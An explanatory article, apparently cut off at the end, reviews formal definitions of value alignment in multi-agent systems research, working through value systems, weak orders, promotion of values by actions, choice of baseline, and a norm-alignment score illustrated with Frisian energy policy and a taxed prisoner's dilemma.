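# Formal definitions of value alignment and the aggregation of value systems to rank decisions

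## Values, options and the models used to describe them

Value alignment is the problem of getting an artificial agent to decide in ways that agree with human values. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that some gave no definition of value alignment and that the definitions in the rest were "diverse and often shallow". Researchers in multi-agent systems, the field that studies software agents and people acting in a shared environment, have tried to be more exact. They usually define an action as aligned with a value when it promotes the value, meaning that it makes the world better by that value's standard. An action that makes the world worse by that standard demotes the value and is misaligned with it. Using this definition requires knowing what a value is, what sort of thing it ranks, and how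 to describe the world before and after an action.

### One decision and its parts

In the spring of 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân consulted its residents about future energy policy. According to TU Delft's *Energy in Súdwest-Fryslân*, 1,376 people took part, and each divided 100 points among six policies. The municipality could take the lead, have residents generate their own energy, wait to see what the market offered, confine large-scale generation to a few places, specialise in storing energy, or become an energy supplier for the rest of the Netherlands.

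These policies affect what residents care about in different ways. Many participants thought the market would be cheap, but doubted that it would account for harm to the landscape. Home generation appealed to people who wanted control over their own supply, though some feared it would be expensive for individual households. Supplying the whole country might bring in money but also wreck the Frisian countryside. More than half of the participants gave that policy no points.

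Cost-effectiveness, the landscape and self-determination are values here, meaning standards by which people judge the policies better or worse. The six policies are the options, which the literature also calls alternatives or actions, depending on the setting. A resident's ranking orders the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties.

The points show what a resident prefers but not why, as *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) observes about this same consultation. Some participants thought that confining large-scale generation to a few places would protect the landscape by keeping wind and solar parks out of everywhere else. Another resident could think that the clustered turbines only damage it. These two may care about the landscape equally but disagree about how the policy affects it. A third resident might agree with the second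 that the turbines spoil the view but have different priorities, and support them because cheap power matters more to her.

α_i(v,a) is person i's judgement of how far action a promotes value v, from −1 for the strongest demotion, through 0, to 1 for the strongest promotion. w_i(v) is the priority that person i gives to value v, and each person's priorities sum to one. With invented numbers, the first resident might have α(landscape, cluster) = 0.6 and the second −0.6, both with w(landscape) = 0.5. The third also has α(landscape, cluster) = −0.6, but with w(landscape) = 0.1. Lera-Leri and colleagues instead use w_i, with no value attached, for the influence of a person or country on the group's result.

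Lera-Leri and colleagues define a person's value system as having four parts: the values relevant to the decision, the options, the person's judgements of each option under each value, and the person's priorities among the values. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024), which also uses the Frisian data, defines the term more narrowly, as a set of values and a ranking of them by importance. A separate table links values to options, with a one where a value is relevant to an option and a zero where it is not. A resident who thinks clustering saves the landscape and one who thinks it ruins the landscape would have the same entry in this table, since that value is relevant for both.

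Keeping judgements and priorities apart also matters in much smaller decisions. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing, who each score both options from 1 to 7 for power, tradition and safety. Two of them give the private car a 3 for safety, but one assigns safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3, so the same low score counts twice as heavily for the first. The 1 to 7 scale shows which option a friend considers safer, but unlike the scale from −1 to 1, it has no natural point at which an option stops helping safety and starts to harm it.

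Judgements can differ between whole cultures. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Western mourners, who think that wearing black to a funeral promotes respect, and Asian cultures, which favour white. Both groups value respect, and may well give it the same priority, but α differs between them. The 2022 paper assigns each person two judgement functions per value, one for performing an action and one for not performing it, so that a person can think it admirable to do something without thinking it shameful not to. The 2024 version has only the function for performing an action.

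### What researchers took from psychology

Most of this work takes its idea of a value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Understanding values* (2022) lists six features that all values share. Values are beliefs linked to emotion. They refer to desirable goals that motivate action, and they apply across different actions and situations. They serve as standards for evaluating actions, policies, people and events. People order them by importance, and the relative importance of several values guides their actions.

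This account is attractive partly because it rests on empirical research. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, wanted a notion of value that was grounded in such research and tied to behaviour, and Schwartz's definition met both requirements. The account is probably also attractive because it is easy to express mathematically. A standard becomes a function that scores things, and because the standard transcends particular actions, the same function can score both an energy policy and a traffic rule. An order of importance becomes a list of weights. Noriega and Plaza, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, make this translation explicit. They quote Schwartz's definition and then restate it as working assumptions, including that values determine preferences between states of the world and that values may conflict.

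The formal definitions leave out the link Schwartz draws between values and feeling. He also holds that values rarely enter awareness in everyday decisions, which fits poorly with a model in which an agent consults a table of scores. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that their model may not match how people reason morally, but hypothesise that it can still represent the outcomes of human deliberation closely enough. They leave testing this to later work. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, let the people affected name the values that matter instead of keeping Schwartz's list of ten basic values. They then tie each abstract value to properties that a computer can check. For one mutual-aid app, fairness meant that nobody asks for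 more help than they offer. A community supporting older people rejected that definition and took fairness to mean an even division of work among the volunteers.

### Goals, preferences and norms

A goal is something an agent can achieve and then stop pursuing. If the council aims to generate as much electricity as the municipality uses, it meets that goal once it does so, but the landscape can still get better or worse. According to Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Al-Abdulkarim (2016), in *Computational Modelling of Practical Reasoning Using Transition Diagrams*, agents choose actions for the goals they expect to achieve, and achieving those goals promotes values. Several plans may reach the same goal but differ in the values they promote or demote along the way, and *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) aims to resolve such cases. Schwartz blurs the distinction a little by describing values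 as referring to desirable goals, but he means broad aims such as security or independence, which people never finish pursuing.

A preference puts one option ahead of another, all things considered, and a value is one of those considerations. In an example from Liscio and colleagues, someone who installed solar panels may have been motivated by sustainability, economic efficiency, both or neither. The terms are easily confused because many authors write "value preferences" for what are called priorities here, and because Sierra and colleagues formally define a value as a set of preferences between states of the world. Those preferences reflect only one standard, so a person can rank one state above another for the sake of the landscape and still prefer the other overall.

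A norm is a rule that permits, forbids, taxes or rewards actions. Schwartz separates norms from values because norms usually refer to specific actions or situations. In the formal work, the more useful difference is that norms change the outcomes of actions. In an example from Sierra and colleagues, a person who has x and receives a salary ends up with x plus the full salary if there are no taxes, but x plus 0.8 of the salary under a 20% income tax. People can then judge a norm, such as this tax, by whether it is aligned with a value such as equality.

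### Weak orders

To judge anything by a value, one needs at least a way to say that one thing is as good as another or better. The standard tool is the weak order. Read x ≼ y as "y is at least as good as x". The relation ≼ is a weak order on a set if it meets two conditions:

- It is total: for any x and y in the set, x ≼ y or y ≼ x (or both).
- It is transitive: if x ≼ y and y ≼ z, then x ≼ z.

If x ≼ y and y ≼ x, then x and y are tied, written x ∼ y. If only x ≼ y holds, y is strictly better, written x ≺ y. "Weak" means that ties are allowed.

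Any function that assigns numbers to options produces a weak order, with higher numbers better. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use two car routes as their example. The route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability; the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The city route therefore ranks first for efficiency and the highway ranks first for sustainability. The highway is 0.3 worse on efficiency and 0.8 better on sustainability, but the orders omit these amounts, so a traveller who has only the orders cannot weigh the loss against the gain. This is one reason why much of the literature works with numbers such as α and w, even when the final result is only a ranking.

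Totality is a strong requirement because it excludes anyone who finds two things incomparable, which is different from finding them equally good. *Social Practices* (2022) allows for incomparability by treating each value as a partial order, in which some pairs of states stay unranked. Liscio and colleagues rank values by importance instead of ranking states. They acknowledge that people may find some values incomparable, but they require a total ranking as a first step because combining partial orders fairly is hard.

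### States, actions and steps

Sierra and colleagues model the world, and how actions change it, as a transition system (S, A, T). S is the set of possible states of the world, A is the set of available actions, and T ⊆ S × A × S is the set of transitions between states. A transition (s, a, s′) means that action a leads from state s to state s′.

A toy version of the Frisian decision needs three states. In s₀ the municipality has no wind turbines. In s₁ it has a number of turbines on one site, and in s₂ it has the same number scattered across the countryside. The actions are cluster, scatter and consolidate, and T contains three steps:

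| From | Action | To |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | cluster | s₁ |
| s₀ | scatter | s₂ |
| s₂ | consolidate | s₁ |

Suppose a resident ranks these states by two values. For the landscape, no turbines is best and scattered turbines are worst, so s₂ ≺ s₁ ≺ s₀. For clean energy, s₀ ≺ s₁ ∼ s₂, because the turbines produce the same power wherever they stand. A norm would change T. For example, if the province banned turbines outside one site, the second step would disappear.

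Real actions have less certain results, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues replace the set of steps with probabilities, where T(s, a, s′) is the chance of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s. This also lets them represent a norm that people sometimes break, because the same forbidden action can lead to one state if the authorities detect and punish it and to another if they do not.

### The consequentialist assumption

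In the toy example the values rank states, and an action is good or bad for a value because of the state it leads to. Sierra and colleagues state this as an assumption of their theory and call it consequentialist, after the ethical theories that judge acts by their outcomes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that consequentialism is "by far" the most used ethical theory in work on agents that reason about values. It fits Schwartz reasonably well, since he thinks people judge things by their "possible consequences for their cherished values". It is also convenient, because anyone who can rank the states and knows which state each action leads to can judge every action.

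The judgement function α does not depend on consequentialism. A mourner can report that black clothes promote respect without any theory about the state of the world after the funeral. A researcher who derives α from a ranking of states does assume consequentialism, and the drawback is that different actions can become indistinguishable. If the council could get from s₀ to s₁ either by persuading residents or by deceiving them, both methods would receive the same judgement unless the description of s₁ included the deception. Osman and d'Inverno can avoid this because the properties they attach to a value can concern the action itself, such as a rule that lying is never acceptable. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge another drawback, that consequentialism eventually commits them to values that can be measured against one another.

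(Liscio and colleagues also adopt the view that valuing is "deliberatively consequential". In spite of the name, this is a claim about psychology, that people treat what they value as a reason when they deliberate. It takes no position on whether outcomes alone make an act right.)

Even with an agreed ranking of the three states, whether clustering the turbines promotes the landscape depends on which state it is compared with. Clustering is worse for the landscape than s₀, where the council started, but better than s₂, where the council might have gone instead. The residents who disagreed about clustering may have had the same ranking in mind but compared clustering with different states, so a definition of promotion has to specify the state used for comparison.

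Clustering also helps clean energy, regardless of its effect on the landscape. The people of Súdwest-Fryslân differ in their judgements and priorities, so somebody has to decide how to combine several values into one person's ranking, and then how to combine many people's value systems into a ranking for the municipality.

Models also differ in whether they evaluate single actions or whole sequences. Suppose a council scatters its turbines and later consolidates them. The second step plainly improves the landscape, but the final state is the same as if the council had clustered the turbines at the start, and it is worse than s₀. The consolidation therefore earns credit when evaluated alone, even though within the whole sequence it repairs some of the damage that the council itself did. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez,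 Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) defines its weak orders over whole sequences of states and actions, while Lera-Leri and colleagues evaluate single actions.

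## What it is for an action to promote or demote a value

The idea of promoting a value came into multi-agent systems from the study of argument, particularly legal argument. Two parties to a lawsuit can agree on the facts, reason without error and still disagree about who should win. Atkinson and Bench-Capon recount in *Value-based Argumentation* that Berman and Hafner, two researchers in AI and law, proposed in 1993 that when precedents leave a case open, the court should find for the side whose victory better serves the social purposes of the law. A decade later, this idea became a general model of disagreement.

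### Values attached to arguments

*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) extends a standard model of disputes, which consists of a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. It adds a set of values, a function that assigns one value to each argument, and a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values. Argument A defeats argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's.

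His example is a debate about tax. One side wants higher taxes to promote equality, and the other wants lower taxes to promote enterprise. Each side accepts that the other's policy would have its promised effect, and both sides value both equality and enterprise. The two arguments attack each other. For an audience that ranks equality first, the attack from the enterprise side fails and the argument for higher taxes stands. An audience that ranks enterprise first reaches the opposite conclusion.

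This works well for disagreements about priorities, but it takes for granted which values an action promotes. Whoever builds the model attaches equality to the argument for higher taxes. Someone who doubts that higher taxes make people more equal can add a counterargument, but the model doesn't describe society before and after the tax, which would help settle the question.

### Labelling the steps between states

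Atkinson and Bench-Capon supplied that description. They began with an argument scheme, a template for justifying an action: in the current circumstances we should perform this action, which will bring about new circumstances, which will realise a goal, which will promote a value. The goal is what is desirable about the new circumstances, and the value is why it is desirable. The scheme comes with critical questions that an opponent can ask, such as whether the action has the stated consequences, whether another action would promote the same value, or whether a side effect demotes a different one.

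Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, then restated the scheme for a transition system with several agents. Q is the set of states, and a joint action consists of one action by each agent, so that the result of what one agent does can depend on the others. To this they added a set of values V and a valuation function:

δ : Q × Q × V → {+, −, =}

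The function δ takes the state where a step begins, the state where it ends and a value. It returns + if the step promotes the value, − if it demotes the value, and = if it does neither. An agent has an argument for doing its part in a joint action if δ returns + for the resulting step and at least one of the agent's values. An opponent can object that the action does not promote the value, so δ does not return +, or make the stronger objection that the action demotes the value, so δ returns −.

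The labels "promote" and "demote" apply to transitions between states, not to the states themselves. In *States, Goals and Values*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example that reaching a state in which a person has 100 promotes wealth only if she had less before.

In the toy version of the Frisian decision, the resident's rankings of the three states lead to these labels:

| Step | Landscape | Clean energy |
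|---|---|---|
| Cluster (from no turbines to one site) | − | + |
| Scatter (from no turbines to many sites) | − | + |
| Consolidate (from many sites to one site) | + | = |

Clustering and scattering get the same labels, even though this resident thinks scattering is worse for the landscape, because the labels record only the direction of a change, not its size.

Even so, an agent can achieve a lot with well-chosen labels. In an old puzzle, a farmer has to take a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If he leaves them alone together, the dog will eat the chicken or the chicken will eat the seeds. Atkinson and Bench-Capon show in *Value-based Argumentation* that the farmer can solve this without planning ahead, by choosing the action with the best labels at each crossing. At one point he has to bring the chicken back, which looks like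 a setback. They handle this by treating the return of a possession as a smaller setback to progress than going back to an earlier situation. That label is reasonable, but it is easier to think of if you already know the solution.

### Values as orderings

The function δ returns labels but no reasons for them. In *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues object to this on two grounds. First, labelling takes a lot of work, because n states and m values require m × n² labels. Even the toy turbine example, with three states and two values, needs 18. Second, when two people disagree about whether a step promotes fun, each can only point to their own labels.

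They propose to treat a value as an ordering of outcomes from worse to better by that value's standard. It is like a weak order, except that it may leave some pairs unranked. If q₁ <ᵥ q₂ means that q₂ is strictly better than q₁ for value v, and q₁ ≡ᵥ q₂ means that they are equally good, the labels follow:

- δ(q₁, q₂, v) = + if q₁ <ᵥ q₂
- δ(q₁, q₂, v) = − if q₂ <ᵥ q₁
- δ(q₁, q₂, v) = 0 if q₁ ≡ᵥ q₂

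If the ordering leaves q₁ and q₂ unranked, the step between them has no label at all.

People can argue about an ordering because they can break a value down into its parts. For example, one house buyer thinks a central neighbourhood is more fun because she can go out with her friends, while another thinks fun means being close to nature. Comfort depends on quiet and size, and size depends on floor area, which anyone can measure. Each of these links is a reason, and other reasons can defeat it. A bigger house tends to be more comfortable, but perhaps not if it is next to a motorway.

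Deriving the labels from an ordering also restricts which labels are possible. *States, Goals and Values* gives the example of a train on a circular track, which is away from a tunnel, waiting to enter it, or inside it. Moving from away to waiting, from waiting to inside, and from inside back to away all promote progress. No ordering of the three states can produce these labels, because each state would have to be better than itself. An ordering can produce them only if the description of the state includes something like the distance travelled.

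Another example in the same paper is Jane, whose happiness depends on being rich and famous. Any step that ends with her rich and famous promotes her happiness, even if she was already rich and famous before it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call this a maintenance goal. δ can count keeping things as they are as promoting a value, but an ordering cannot, because it gives a 0 to a step between two states that are equally good by Jane's standard.

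Neither approach measures how much an action promotes or demotes a value. Van der Weide and colleagues acknowledge that this leads to "weird results" in their own system. If a buyer ranks cost above a central location, a suburban house that is one dollar cheaper ranks above a house downtown. They suggest fixing this by adding distances between outcomes.

### Judgements by degree

The obvious way to add distances is to replace the labels with numbers. Atkinson and Bench-Capon mention in a footnote to *Taking the Long View* that their functions could return numbers. Sierra and colleagues give each pair of states a number from −1 to 1 for how much a person prefers one state to the other with respect to a value, and use these numbers to calculate how well a norm aligns with that value.

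Lera-Leri and colleagues assign the number to the action itself, using the judgement function α_i(v,a). In their funeral example, a Western mourner might have α₁(respect, wearing black) = 0.8, and a mourner from a culture that expects white might have α₂(respect, wearing black) = −0.8 (the numbers are invented).

α does not record why the mourners disagree. Jane and her counterpart Mary are each offered a job abroad that would make them rich and famous but separate them from their partners. Both value happiness. Jane's happiness depends on success, so taking the job promotes it. Mary's depends on living in the same country as her partner, so taking the job demotes it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon write down the rule behind each label, so the two women can discuss their reasons. Mary can ask, for example, whether Jane will really be happy in a long-distance relationship. If the mourners have only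 0.8 and −0.8, they have nothing to discuss until somebody explains the customs behind the numbers.

Some of these disagreements may be about two different values that share a name. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) discusses people who all value security, some of whom associate it with gun control and others with owning a gun for self-defence. The paper suggests splitting security into public security and personal security. The two groups might then agree about how guns affect each value and differ only in their priorities. Splitting the value would not help the mourners much, since they seem to mean the same thing by respect and disagree only about which colour expresses it. Their opposite judgements have to stay, and anyone who wants a group decision has to reconcile them.

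A single number per action is also insufficient when refraining from the action needs its own judgement. Like Lera-Leri and colleagues in 2022, Abia Alonso and colleagues therefore define each value by a pair of functions that return numbers from −1 to 1. For an action a in a context c, v⁺(a,c) measures how good or bad it is to perform the action, and v⁻(a,c) how good or bad it is not to perform it. In their example, the context is a traffic accident and the value is benevolence. Helping scores v⁺(help, accident) = 1 and not helping scores v⁻(help, accident) = −1.

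The scores for doing an action and for not doing it need not be opposites. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) consider someone who finds litter in her path. For civility, cleaning it up scores 0.8, but leaving it scores 0, because the litter isn't hers. Kicking it out of the way scores −1 and refraining from kicking it scores 1. A single α could distinguish cleaning from kicking, but it couldn't represent the difference between cleaning up litter, which is admirable but optional, and helping at an accident, where doing nothing is also bad.

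Serramia and colleagues do impose one condition on the pair:

v⁺(a) · v⁻(a) ≤ 0

This means the two scores can't both be positive or both be negative, so an action that is bad to perform must be good or neutral to leave undone. The condition rules out a kind of case that is a problem for most of these definitions.

### Better than what?

Suppose a patient is fairly well but has a disease that will soon get much worse. Her current state satisfies the value of health to degree 0.8. A harsh treatment would leave her at 0.6, and without it she would fall to 0.1.

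| Option | Health afterwards | Compared with before | Compared with inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.6 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| No treatment | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0 |

Whether an action promotes or demotes a value depends on the baseline, which is the state its outcome is compared with. A treatment that slows a patient's decline without stopping it demotes health if the baseline is the patient's health before treatment, but promotes health if the baseline is what the patient's health would have been without treatment.

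Both δ and the orderings of van der Weide and colleagues use the state before the action as the baseline. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's transition systems, doing nothing is an action open to every agent, so it gets a label too. The treatment and doing nothing both get a − for health, so a doctor who relied on these labels would have an argument against each option and none for either.

The doctor can choose using numbers, because −0.2 is better than −0.7. She would make the same choice with any fixed baseline, since subtracting the same amount from both options leaves the difference at 0.5. An agent that only wants the best option can therefore ignore the baseline problem. The baseline matters to agents that care about the sign, such as those that follow a rule against demoting health.

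The baseline also matters to agents that treat losses differently from gains, because it determines what counts as a loss. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest in *States, Goals and Values* that an agent could give priority to avoiding losses, as many people do in psychological experiments. A loss-averse Mary would turn down the job abroad even if she ranked money above happiness, because she would lose happiness and only gain money. If her relationship were about to end anyway, she would lose little happiness by going, compared with doing nothing.

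van der Weide and colleagues run into the same question when they ask what makes a result good enough to be a goal. It might have to be better than the current situation, better than the result of some standard action such as doing nothing, or better than what other agents achieve. Or the agent might be under an obligation to reach a certain level. They leave the question open.

*Taking the Long View* offers a way to credit the treatment while still comparing outcomes with the state before the action. Atkinson and Bench-Capon extend their scheme to look beyond the next state, which allows more kinds of reasons. An action can maintain something that is already true, or prevent something that was possible before the action and never happens afterwards. If the treatment rules out organ failure, the doctor has a health reason to give it. She also has a health reason not to, because it reduces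 the patient's present wellbeing. Recognizing both reasons seems closer to how a doctor would think about the case than applying a single label. But no ranking of values can decide between the two reasons, because both appeal to the same value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that some kinds of reason could count for more than others, and leave the details to future work.

The paired functions come closest to solving the problem. Suppose that v⁺ and v⁻ both measure the change from before. Then v⁺(treat) = −0.2 and v⁻(treat) = −0.7, and the difference between them is

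v⁺(treat) − v⁻(treat) = (0.6 − 0.8) − (0.1 − 0.8) = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

The starting point cancels out of the difference between the two numbers, which leaves the comparison with inaction, so the pair contains both answers. Serramia and colleagues use half of this difference to score a norm that makes an action obligatory. But their condition excludes these numbers, because −0.2 times −0.7 is 0.14, which is greater than zero. They can still describe the case if v⁺ stands for how praiseworthy the treatment is, since a doctor can deserve praise for a treatment that leaves her patient worse off than before. But then v⁺ no longer measures a change in the patient's health, and somebody has to decide how praiseworthy the treatment is. Abia Alonso and colleagues do not state the condition, so under their definition both options can be bad, which seems right for this patient.

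Philosophers have debated the same problem for desires. According to one popular theory, a person has a reason to do something if it would promote one of her desires. On the best-known accounts of promotion, an act promotes a desire if it makes the desire more likely to be satisfied than it would be under some baseline. Stephen Finlay's *The Reasons that Matter* (2006) uses not doing the act as the baseline, while Mark Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) uses doing nothing.

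These baselines differ when a person who didn't do the act would do something else. Suppose a doctor has two drugs, each certain to cure her patient, and will give him the second if she doesn't give him the first. He is certain to recover either way, so on Finlay's account giving him the first drug does not promote her desire to cure him, which sounds wrong. Schroeder's account avoids this result, because the patient would stay ill if she did nothing. But if he would certainly have recovered without any drug, Schroeder's account also implies that the drug does not promote her desire, even though it cures him.

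Jeff Behrends and Joshua DiPaolo, in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire* (2011), rejected both accounts because of cases with this structure, where an act seems to promote a desire that is just as likely to be satisfied at the baseline. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Problems for Pure Probabilism about Promotion* (2015), concluded that raising the probability is only one way of promoting a desire, and that an act can also promote a desire by causing something that better fits what the person wants. Fit comes in degrees, much like the satisfaction of a value, so a formal version of this idea would again need to specify a baseline for measuring improvement.

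The case of the patient who would recover anyway is a minor problem for an agent deciding what to do, because the doctor loses nothing by not giving him the drug, whether or not giving it counts as promoting her desire. The case is a more serious problem for a theory of what reasons people have.

The debate is still useful here because neither Finlay nor Schroeder compares the act with how things stood beforehand. A case like the sick patient's could not arise with probabilities. Before the doctor decides, the probability of a cure is an average of the probability if she treats the patient and the probability if she doesn't, weighted by how likely she is to treat him, so it can't be higher than both. But a state can satisfy a value now and soon stop satisfying it, whatever anyone does. Comparing before with after then mixes up the effects of the treatment with the effects of the disease.

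Comparison with inaction is therefore the better way to judge what an action contributes, but an action can promote a value by this test even when a better action is available. If another treatment would leave the patient at 0.7, the one that leaves her at 0.6 still promotes health compared with doing nothing. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's critical questions help here, since one of them is whether there are other ways of promoting the same value. In their 2007 version, however, an alternative counts only if its own label is +, and the better treatment is also labelled − when the baseline is the state before the action.

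### Promoting and honouring

These baselines all assume that what matters is how far a value is satisfied. Philip Pettit's essay *Consequentialism* (1991) distinguishes promoting a value from honouring it. Promoting a value means doing whatever leads to the most of it overall, while honouring it means acting in accordance with it oneself, even if that results in less of it overall.

Suppose that by breaking one promise, you can prevent five other people from breaking theirs. Someone who wants to promote promise-keeping will break the promise, because one broken promise is better than five. Someone who honours promise-keeping will keep it.

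A model whose states record only the number of broken promises cannot express the second attitude. There are no broken promises at the start, one if you break yours, and five if you keep it. Breaking the promise is therefore an improvement compared with inaction. Compared with the initial state, both breaking and keeping the promise get a −, because the other five people break theirs if you keep yours, so this comparison doesn't capture honouring either. To honour promise-keeping in this model, an agent would need an ordering in which five broken promises are better than one, which would get ordinary cases wrong. The original δ has the same limitation, since it takes only the states before and after as inputs.

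Putting more into the states can get around this. Van der Weide and colleagues rank outcomes, and in their framework an outcome can include how pleasant the action was and everything that happened before it. An agent could rank every outcome in which it broke a promise below every outcome in which it didn't. This gives the right answer in the example, but it changes the value from promise-keeping to something like "promise-keeping by me", so each agent needs its own ordering. It also fails if the five broken promises would be the agent's own. An agent that wants to break as few promises as possible over its lifetime will break one now to avoid breaking five later. For the agent to keep its promise in this case too, the ordering would have to treat the promise at hand differently from the others.

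A more direct solution is to label the action itself. Atkinson and Bench-Capon added a function for this purpose in *Taking the Long View*:

ε : J × V → {+, −, =}

J is the set of joint actions. In one example, Tom enjoys fishing and Dick doesn't. They end up with fish whichever of them goes, so the states before and after are the same in both cases. But only Tom's fishing promotes pleasure, and ε can reflect this because it does not depend on the resulting state. Similarly, ε can assign − to breaking a promise regardless of what happens next.

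This allows a model to represent honouring, but does not give it priority. Breaking your promise demotes promise-keeping in itself, but also prevents five broken promises, so there is one argument against breaking it and one for it, both appealing to the same value. In Bench-Capon's framework, an attack always succeeds when the two arguments have the same value, so these two defeat each other whatever the audience's priorities are. Those priorities can resolve a conflict between different values, such as equality and enterprise, but not one between two arguments that both appeal to promise-keeping.

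The judgement functions can express honouring most easily because they score actions directly. A person can set α(promise-keeping, break a promise) = −1. The functions of Abia Alonso and colleagues also take a context, so they can represent the difference between honouring a value and promoting it. Someone who promotes promise-keeping will give breaking a promise a negative v⁺ in most contexts, but a positive one when it prevents five other promises from being broken. Someone who honours promise-keeping will give it a negative v⁺ even then.

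The functions can express both attitudes because people supply the scores. If a researcher calculates α from a ranking of states, as a consequentialist would, α can express honouring only if the states do. Most existing systems have this limitation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention one exception, prima facie duty learning, which learns general principles about how to act from people's choices between actions. They point out that these principles may not correspond to any values people hold.

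People also disagree about how much weight honouring should have. If breaking a promise scores −1 and an agent adds up its scores for several values, it will break any promise when the gain in the other values is large enough. Some people who honour promises would accept this, but others think that certain acts are wrong whatever the benefits. To accommodate the second view, Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest a different kind of objection, that the action is morally unacceptable, which no preference between values can override. They are not sure that agents should always have such constraints, or even that they ever should.

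## Alignment as a measured change towards preferred states

An absolute constraint of this kind is part of the agent. Legislators and the operators of online platforms usually can't build one into the people and programs they deal with, so they make norms instead. A norm affects many decisions by many agents, so judging it by a value means adding up its effects, as Sierra and colleagues' definition of alignment does.

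### A score for a norm

The definition starts from Prf(s, s′), a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much a person prefers state s′ to state s with respect to one value. In the toy version of the Frisian decision, suppose the resident's landscape preferences are −0.4 for clustering the turbines, −0.8 for scattering them and 0.4 for consolidating scattered turbines on one site.

The alignment of a norm n with a value v is the average of Prf over every step of every path in the world with that norm:

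Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over all steps of all paths) / (total number of steps in all paths)

A positive score means the norm is aligned with the value, and a negative score means it is misaligned. The relative alignment of two norms is the difference between their scores.

Without any norm, the toy world has four paths: cluster, scatter, consolidate, and scatter followed by consolidate. Their changes add up to −0.4 − 0.8 + 0.4 + (−0.8 + 0.4) = −1.2 over five steps, an average of −0.24. If the province bans turbines outside one site, only clustering and consolidating remain, and the average is (−0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0. The relative alignment of the ban, compared with having no norm, is 0.24.

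Part of that advantage is spurious. The ban gets credit for consolidation, but under the ban a municipality that starts without turbines cannot reach a state with anything to consolidate. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, avoid this by starting every path from a fixed initial state. If all paths start without turbines, the average is −0.4 both with and without the ban, so the ban has no advantage.

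Worlds with loops cause a more basic problem. Suppose the council can also dismantle clustered turbines. It could then cluster, dismantle, cluster again and so on, which gives infinitely many paths. Both sums in the definition are then infinite, so the average is undefined. The solution is to consider only paths with a fixed number of steps, l, because excluding just the infinitely long paths would still leave infinitely many finite ones. If there are finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many paths of length l, though often too many to list. Sierra and colleagues therefore draw x of them at random, add up Prf over all their steps, and divide by x · l.

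Fixing the path length also makes two versions of the definition give the same result. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) averages the changes within each path first, and then averages over the paths. When path lengths differ, this makes a step in a short path count for more than a step in a long one. In the toy world without the ban, the result is −0.25 instead of −0.24.

### Taxing the prisoner's dilemma

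Sierra and colleagues illustrate the definition with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, here called Ann and Ben, each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 9 and the other receives nothing. They play repeatedly, and the state (x, y) records Ann's and Ben's total payoffs so far.

The value is equality. Inequality in a state is |x − y| / max(x, y), and Prf is the inequality before the round minus the inequality after it. Sierra and colleagues compare three norms: no tax, an incremental tax that takes 3 from a payoff of 6 and 5 from a payoff of 9, and a tax of one third on everything. Suppose both players have 6, and Ben then defects while Ann cooperates:

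| Norm | Payoffs of 0, 3, 6 and 9 after tax | New state | Prf for equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0, 3, 6, 9 | (6, 15) | −0.6 |
| Incremental tax | 0, 3, 3, 4 | (6, 10) | −0.4 |
| One-third tax | 0, 2, 4, 6 | (6, 12) | −0.5 |

The incremental tax reduces equality the least, but only by making Ben poorer, since nobody in this game receives the tax money.

People mean different things by equality, so Sierra and colleagues give three further formulas, all from Ann's point of view. They use her proportional gain, (x′ − x) / max(x′, x), where x′ is her total after the round:

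- Equality as long as Ann does not lose: her proportional gain multiplied by one minus the inequality after the round.
- Ann's gain as long as equality does not fall: half her proportional gain minus half of Ben's.
- Ann's gain regardless of equality: her proportional gain alone.

Applying all four to an untaxed round that starts from (6, 6) shows how they differ:

| What happens | Less inequality | Equality without loss | Gain without inequality | Own gain |
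|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only Ann defects | −0.6 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Only Ben defects | −0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |

The "gain without inequality" formula does not match its description. Ann gets her best score when she exploits Ben, even though equality falls sharply. Two of the other formulas, "equality without loss" and "own gain", can never be negative because accumulated winnings never shrink, so no norm in this game could count as misaligned under either.

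For the simulation, Sierra and colleagues drew 20,000 games of ten rounds for each setting. In most settings one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random. The table shows which norm was best aligned:

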